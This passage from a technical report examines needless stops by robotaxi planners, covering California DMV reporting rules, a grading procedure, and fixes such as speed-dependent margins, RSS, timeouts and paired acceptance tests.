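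The company must send its instruction within two minutes, but the limit doesn't cover how long the car takes to leave. A car whose planner wrongly treats the lane as blocked could receive the instruction promptly and still not move. In that case, the relevant requirement is that remote staff or an official can move the car.

Police can also issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The Assembly's paper gives the start date as 1 January 2026, but the adopted rules set it as 1 July. The notices carry no set penalty. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, argued in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that keeping a record of violations may be enough to change its behaviour. That seems plausible only if the DMV acts on the record.

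#### Which stops a company must report

California's DMV now requires companies with driverless cars in commercial service to report "vehicle immobilizations" every quarter. California DMV (2026) defines an immobilization as a stop in an active travel lane after which the car can't continue driving and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely.

For each stop, the California DMV asks for the time and place, the speed limit, how many minutes the car was stopped, what people tried before someone drove it, and how they removed it. The company also has to say whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or station, interfered with an emergency scene or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of its cars were stuck within 50 m of each other. These details help in judging how serious a stop was, but they don't include the reason the car stopped, so readers can't tell from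 the reports whether a planner fault was responsible.

The definition also leaves out most of the stops that matter here.

| Event involving a commercial robotaxi | Must the company report it to the DMV? |
|---|---|
| The car blocks a lane until someone tows it | Yes, as an immobilization |
| The car blocks a lane for 20 minutes, then drives on after remote advice | Probably not, because nobody drove or retrieved it |
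| The car brakes hard for a roadside object, then drives on | No, unless it causes a crash |
| The planner refuses a lane change and the car misses its turn | No |

The DMV's definition doesn't seem to cover cars removed by a remote assistant's command, but the reporting form lists such a command among the ways to remove a car, so it isn't certain that these cases are excluded. The difference could be large, since only about 60 of the 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco power cut would count under the definition.

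A company must file a separate report whenever the car's software brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. These reports would be very useful for finding planner faults. Each must name the type of object that triggered the braking, and the options include "roadside object" and "no recognized object". An assessor could check the "roadside object" reports for excessive margins and the "no recognized object" reports for stops that need a different explanation. However, according to the Assembly's paper, the requirement applies only to cars on a testing permit, so the reports don't cover robotaxis in commercial service.

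The DMV also dropped its "disengagement" reports, which recorded every time the automated mode switched off. It explained that the new data should reflect real performance problems and not "operational decisions or conservative safety practices". That distinction makes sense when a test driver takes over as a precaution, but not when the planner is too cautious, because its caution is itself the performance problem.

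#### When the regulator can step in

The DMV can now limit the number of cars, the area or the hours, or require a member of staff on board, where before it could only suspend a permit or do nothing. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could be completed.

The DMV used that phrase for its November 2026 freeway ban on Waymo, according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so it responded to cars that kept going when they should have stopped. A company whose cars repeatedly stopped on quiet streets would probably not meet that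 definition, but the DMV could still impose ordinary restrictions.

### A procedure for grading stops

The assessor first records five facts about the stop and rates each one. The two-minute limit in the table below comes from the California Public Utilities Commission's definition of a stoppage event, and the threshold for high abruptness comes from the DMV's braking reports. The other limits are suggestions.

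| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abruptness | Brakes at up to 2 m/s² | Brakes harder, but below the DMV's threshold | More than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 s, losing at least 3 m/s |
| Location | Out of traffic, or an empty, slow street | A travel lane where others can pass safely | A fast road, ramp, rail track or emergency route, or a place where others must use the oncoming lane |
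| Duration | Under 2 minutes | 2 to 30 minutes | Over 30 minutes, or permanent |
| Recovery | The car moves off by itself | Remote advice gets it moving | Someone has to drive or tow it |
| Vehicles | One | Several close together | Many across an area |

The assessor then gives the stop two grades:

1. **Safety.** Take the higher rating of abruptness and location. If the result is low but duration or vehicles is high, raise it to medium, because somebody is more likely to need to get past.
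2. **Availability.** Take the highest rating of duration, recovery and vehicles. If the car gave up a necessary turn or lane change, the grade is at least medium.

The two grades are best reported separately. An average would give a motorway crash and a long wait in a side street the same middling score, although they need different responses.

| Case | Safety | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop at 100 km/h, then the car drives on after 10 seconds | High | Low |
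| Gentle stop on an empty street, ended by remote advice after 5 minutes | Low | Medium |
| Autoware's simulated halt between two boxes, assuming others can pass | Medium, or high if it braked hard | High |
| Apollo's missed turn in simulation | Low | Medium |
| Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut | Medium or high, depending on the junction | High |

The Autoware case has a range because Wan and colleagues do not report how hard the car braked. For the power cut, assessors could also disagree about whether a line of stopped cars left room for an ambulance.

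A larger disagreement concerns which stop to grade. A fault should get the grade of the worst stop it could cause on the roads where the car is meant to operate, rather than the grade of a single incident, because an attacker who knows about the fault can choose where to use it. Autoware's margin around stationary objects can stop a car in a 3.6 m lane. It could therefore stop one on a single-lane motorway ramp, so its safety grade is high. Apollo's stop-sign fault rates lower for abruptness because the car has to stop at the sign anyway, but it could still rate high for location if the junction is outside a fire station. A developer might object that this grades a stop that has never happened, but the same is true of most security faults when someone first reports them.

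A scene that stops one car may also stop others with the same software, so the number of vehicles matters too. The assessor can count the cars that stopped in an incident, but for a fault it is fairer to estimate how many would reach the scene before the operator noticed and rerouted them. That estimate depends on how closely the operator watches its fleet.

People may also disagree about whether abruptness should count for less when only a tailgater would hit the robotaxi. The grade measures danger, so abruptness should count just as much even if, as a developer could argue, the tailgater is to blame. The calculation for unequal brakes also shows that a driver who keeps a two-second gap can crash.

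The procedure grades how bad a stop is but not how likely it is. Under ISO 26262, assessors also consider how often a situation arises, and under ISO/SAE 21434, they consider how feasible an attack is. Two assessors who agree on every grade could still disagree about what to fix first if one expects parked bicycles at stop signs every day and the other worries more about a rare crash on a ramp.

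## Reducing unjustified stops without adding collisions

A developer can always reduce needless stops by making the car less cautious, but the car may then hit something. Wan and colleagues think this is why eight of the nine faults they report are hard to fix. Developers may already have tuned the cautious settings for safety, so loosening them could bring back the collisions the settings were meant to prevent.

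### Repairing code and settings

The simplest repairs change one line of code or a single number. Adding one line fixes Apollo's faulty view calculation by clearing the marker before the program examines the next object. This repair doesn't make the car less cautious, because the limit on how much of the view an object may block stays the same.

*SafePlanner* patched four of the 15 causes of hazardous cases it had found in Apollo 7.0, including the stop-sign deadlock and the stall caused by a gap between lanes. Those four account for 186 of the 520 cases, or 36%. All four problems disappeared after the patches, and later tests showed no apparent side effects.

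This check is weak because the paper does not report how many tests were run after patching, and its scenarios used one simulator and one other vehicle. A patch that made Apollo hit pedestrians would have passed, because the scenarios contained no pedestrians.

The number of tests matters because rare side effects are easy to miss. Suppose a patch causes a collision in one run out of 1,000. The chance that 1,000 test runs show no collision is

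(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%.

The tester needs about 3,000 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) applies the same reasoning to road testing. It estimates that a company would have to drive 30 billion miles to support a claim of one fatal accident per billion hours, and would have to start again after changing one line of planning code.

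Even a small change to a setting can create a hazard. A developer could end the lane-link stall by raising Apollo's allowance from 0.3 to 0.4 m, which would move the limit from 3.8 to 3.9 m. But the planner would then also treat two lanes as neighbours on any road where the 38 cm gap between them is a kerb rather than a map error.

Six of the unpatched causes, which account for 206 cases, lie in the software that optimises the car's path. The researchers warn that changing this software could break scenarios that now work. In one case, Apollo hit a stationary vehicle that it had reliably detected from about 20 m away, because the optimiser prioritises a comfortable ride and kept the car from braking at its full 6 m/s². Letting the car brake harder would prevent that collision, but it could also make a needless stop more abrupt.

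### Margins that vary with speed

Wan and colleagues suggest replacing fixed safety margins with ones that shrink as the car slows down, though they did not test the idea. A slow car drifts less before it can correct its course. If its heading is wrong by an angle *θ* for a time *t*, it moves sideways by

*v* × *t* × sin *θ*.

An error of 1 degree lasting one second shifts the car about 0.17 m at 10 m/s, but only 0.03 m at 2 m/s.

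A developer could add this drift to a fixed allowance of 0.215 m, an invented figure that brings the total to nearly Apollo's usual margin at 10 m/s. The table applies the resulting margin to the 2.7 m lane with a box at each edge. Apollo's fixed 0.4 m margin makes that lane too narrow for a car 2.11 m wide.

| Speed | Margin | Space between the margins | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 0.39 m | 1.92 m | stop |
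| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.30 m | 2.10 m | stop |
| 4 m/s (14 km/h) | 0.28 m | 2.13 m | go |
| 2 m/s (7 km/h) | 0.25 m | 2.20 m | go |

The car fits in the lane only at about 4.6 m/s or slower, so the planner must check whether the car would fit at a speed lower than its current one, and then hold it to that speed. If the planner checks only the current speed, it will reject the lane on approach, accept it after braking, then speed up and reject it again.

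The formula leaves out errors in the detected position of a box and in the car's estimate of its own position, which don't shrink when the car slows. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a parked car's door may open or a child may step out from behind a box, or for the corners of a turning car, which sweep outside the path of its centre. Wan and colleagues also mention vehicle size and changing road conditions. A developer could cover some of these factors with a larger fixed allowance, but the narrow lane leaves room for a total margin of only 0.295 m on each side.

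Slower driving is also a drawback, because someone who puts out boxes could no longer stop the car but could still slow it to a crawl. A better margin also would not prevent stops caused by the bicycles parked at the stop sign, because Apollo wrongly treats them as waiting their turn.

#### The distance rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye. According to *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), RSS lets a car at a safe distance accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits, but requires a car that is too close to carry out a set response within a given time.

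The sideways rule in RSS depends on how fast two cars approach each other sideways, and not directly on their forward speed. It assumes that both drift towards each other during a response time and then brake sideways. For a box, which can't drift, the other car's part drops out and the safe distance becomes

*d* = *μ* + *t*(*v* + *u*)/2 + *u*²/(2*b*), where *u* = *v* + *a* × *t*.

Here *v* is the car's sideways speed, *t* the response time, *a* the maximum sideways acceleration allowed during that time, *b* the sideways braking afterwards, and *μ* a small gap that must remain.

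With invented values of *t* = 0.5 s, *a* = 0.2 m/s², *b* = 0.8 m/s² and *μ* = 0.1 m, and the same heading error of 1 degree, *d* is 0.26 m at 10 m/s and 0.15 m at 2 m/s. A car in the middle of the 2.7 m lane has 0.295 m on each side, so it could pass at either speed. If the developer adds 0.1 m for errors in the boxes' positions, the distances become 0.36 m and 0.25 m, and only the slow car may pass. The two methods then agree, but RSS requires the developer to state each assumption separately, so an assessor can check them.

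The assumed values determine how cautious the car is. Suppose two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 m/s, and the rear car responds within 0.5 s, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the rear car's planner assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the RSS rule for following distance requires a gap of 22 m. If it assumes that the front car could stop instantly, the required gap is 47 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the second assumption would prevent normal traffic flow, and argue that regulators should help set the values.

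However, RSS can't rule out stalls, because its proof covers only collisions and a car that stays stopped forever satisfies its rules. Its rules even forbid a stopped car from setting off while the distance ahead is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want driving to be "useful" as well as safe, but a developer who adopts RSS still needs a separate rule, such as a planning invariant, for when the car must move.

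### Planning for people who react

Some stops happen because the planner assumes that nobody will make room. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stays where it is. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the freezing robot problem.

Better forecasts alone are not enough to prevent unjustified stops. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person would walk, because it has no model of how people and robots cooperate. In a dense crowd, there may be no gap until someone moves aside.

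In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues made the robot plan its own path and everyone else's together. Their method scores each combination of paths by multiplying the plausibility of each path by itself, then multiplies that score by a factor near zero if any two paths come too close.

Suppose a person and a robot meet head-on. The person could walk straight on (plausibility 0.7) or step aside (0.3), and the robot could continue (0.9) or wait (0.1). These numbers are invented.

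| Robot | Person | Score |
|---|---|---|
| goes on | walks straight on | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.006 |
| goes on | steps aside | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| waits | walks straight on | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 |
| waits | steps aside | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 |

The robot continues because that is part of the best combination of its own and the person's actions. A planner that ignored the person's reaction would calculate a 70% chance of a collision and wait.

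The researchers tested the method in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to cross 6 m of floor. They recorded 488 runs using several planners and a human operator. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of the method. At densities near one person per square metre, that version did about as well as the human operator.

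This is good evidence that freezing and collisions can have a common cause and that one improvement can reduce both, but it is weaker evidence about cars. A staff member stayed within a few metres of the robot in every run and probably influenced the crowd, and the 488 runs came from about 800 attempts. A slow robot that misjudges a diner also does far less harm than a car that misjudges a pedestrian. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions of people's behaviour are presumably wrong. In the example, the robot relies on the person to step aside, and a person looking at a phone may not.

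Computing time is another drawback. If a robot can pass each of ten people on the left or the right, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to get past them. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) describes a way to reduce this computation by dividing the possible joint movements into free regions.

*Frozone* (2020) describes a robot planner that doesn't rely on pedestrians to cooperate. The planner predicts which pedestrians could cause the robot to freeze, marks the zone where this would happen and steers away early. The method is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre. A car in a single lane has little room to steer away, so it would mostly have to slow down early.

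For cars, joint planning should help most in merges and at busy crossings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car that changes lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust is too cautious, because it would block traffic. Joint planning can't help with boxes or parked bicycles, because they don't move. It might discourage people who exploit cars that always yield, but only if those people believe the car may keep coming, and it is uncomfortable to design a taxi that way.

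### Timeouts and ways out

A timeout makes the planner reassess a stop after a set wait. The planner could recheck whether an object has moved, edge the car forward for a better view, look for another route or request help. This would turn many permanent stops into short ones, but it would not prevent an emergency stop or undo a missed turn.

Apollo's safeguard at stop signs fails because it depends on how many objects remain on its list. A better condition would be that nothing on the list has moved and nothing is in the car's path. The timer also has to run outside the code that handles any single situation, or it could not end the stop-sign deadlock.

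Too short a timeout is dangerous because a school bus can also stay stopped, and a level crossing can also stay closed, for a long time. When the timeout expires, the planner should therefore be allowed to drop a prediction about what an object will do, but never to ignore an object in its path.

Sometimes the car must be allowed to do what its rules normally forbid. *SafePlanner* suggests temporarily allowing lane changes near junctions when a car is stuck there, and expects that adding such missing functions will take substantial work. RSS has a useful condition for such exceptions. It accepts an evasive manoeuvre only if the car still responds as required to all other road users, so that it doesn't escape one danger by causing another.

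### Checking one sensor against another

Avoiding stops for phantom obstacles requires better evidence about what is there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect any object. This protects against missed objects, but its effect on needless stops depends on how the car combines the systems' outputs.

Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real obstacles and reports a phantom in 1% of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent.

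| The car brakes if | Missed obstacles | Phantom stops |
|---|---|---|
| either of two sensors reports an object | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| both of two sensors report it | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| at least two of three sensors report it | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, the developer can reduce false stops only by missing more real obstacles, or the reverse. Adding a third sensor reduces both errors but requires more hardware and computing. The gain would be smaller in practice because sensor errors are rarely independent. Rain, for example, can affect cameras and lidar at once. The planner can also slow the car when one sensor reports an object and stop when another confirms it.

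None of this touches the nine PlanFuzz faults, because every sensor would agree about the objects.

### Recognising suspicious arrangements

Wan and colleagues also suggest detecting attacks from the placement of roadside objects, but they did not test this idea either. Detection would be difficult because ordinary clutter is much more common than attacks.

Suppose one scene in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 99% of attacks and 1% of ordinary scenes. In a million scenes, it flags about ten attacks and 10,000 harmless scenes, such as bins left out on collection day, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

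It is also unclear how the car should respond when the detector raises an alarm. Hitting a box is just as dangerous if someone put it there on purpose, so the car can't safely pass closer to it just because an alarm suggests that someone did. The detector would be more useful to the operator, who could check whether several cars have stopped at the same place, reroute other cars and report the scene to the developers.

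### Help from remote staff

Remote staff can recognise things the planner has no rule for, such as a bicycle without a rider. But helping takes staff time, there are too few staff when many cars need help at once, and staff can make mistakes. In the 2021 incident with the traffic cones, the Waymo car sent two requests for help and still needed a roadside crew.

A developer also has to decide which of the planner's checks remote staff may override. It seems reasonable to let them correct the planner's guess about what another road user intends, or approve a smaller margin at walking pace. Letting them send the car through an object that its sensors still detect would remove the protection against their mistakes. If staff keep approving the same harmless scene, the planner has a fault that the developer should fix rather than leave to staff.

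### When robotaxis drive into closed areas

Elliot Slade, a passenger, described a May 2026 ride along Highway 101 near San Francisco. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones into a construction zone and sped up. A highway patrol car followed it, with someone shouting at it to stop.

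Waymo recalled the software of 3,871 cars that month. The recall document, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 cases of cars entering construction zones. Six were in Phoenix in April, where cars drove past signs that closed a ramp. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

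The second cause matters here because the car drove into one danger while avoiding another, so it was not simply reckless. A planner can be too cautious about one hazard and too bold about the next within seconds, and no single "caution" setting would correct both errors.

The 2021 car stayed stopped for cones that were not in its way, while the 2026 cars drove between cones that blocked their path. Making the software less cautious around cones would help in the 2021 case but make the 2026 error more likely. To reduce both errors, the software has to identify which lane the cones close. Nothing in the recall document suggests that an attempt to reduce needless stops caused the 13 entries.

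Waymo's new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help cars in these zones. It had restricted freeway driving in the meantime, and began to resume it on 25 June. All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June. The restriction was the surest way to keep cars from entering another construction zone, but it also withdrew freeway service. These measures may not have been enough, since CBS News reported that California's freeway ban in November followed incidents in which robotaxis drove through construction zones.

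### An acceptance test for both errors

A developer can reduce needless stops by accepting more collisions, or vice versa. An acceptance test should therefore measure both on the same scenarios before and after each change.

The scenarios work best in pairs. One scene in each pair is harmless and meets the conditions of a planning invariant, or leaves a gap that the tester has measured as passable. The other differs in one respect that makes stopping right:

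- the box beside the lane stands in the car's path
- the parked bicycle has a rider and is at the stop line
- the pedestrian on the pavement steps into the road
- the row of cones continues across the lane.

A planner that only becomes less cautious will do better on the harmless scenes but worse on the matching dangerous ones. A planner that has learned to tell them apart will improve on the harmless scenes without getting worse on the dangerous ones. The figures below are invented.

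| Version | Unjustified stops in 1,000 harmless scenes | Collisions in 1,000 hazardous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Current planner | 120 | 2 |
| Margin of 0.2 m at every speed | 15 | 9 |
| Margin that varies with speed | 30 | 2 |
| Car that never moves | 1,000 | 0 |

The developer should reject the fixed 0.2 m margin, even though it has the fewest needless stops of the three usable versions. It had nine collisions, and the current planner had two. If the nine include those two, the change added seven collisions and removed none. If the change made no difference to safety, each of those seven differences was equally likely to be an added or a removed collision, so the chance that all seven would be added is 1/2⁷, or 0.8%.

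The variable margin passes, but even if it caused no new collisions in 1,000 scenes, the true rate of new collisions could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Rerunning all 20,635 *SafePlanner* test cases without a new collision would lower that limit to about 1 in 6,900, but only for similar scenes with a single other vehicle.

A test of whether a car drives too boldly should count entries into closed areas as well as collisions. The recall document describes none of the 13 construction-zone entries as a crash, so a test that counted only crashes would have passed the software that drove into those zones. The test should also record how hard the car braked and how much time it lost, because a car that crawls past every box may hold up the street without stopping.

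Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that developers can fit a system to a fixed list of scenarios, and that a simulator realistic for one driving policy may not be realistic for another. The assessor should therefore keep some pairs secret and repeat a sample on a closed track. Two new searches are also worth running after each change, one for harmless scenes that stop the car and one for hazards it now fails to stop for.
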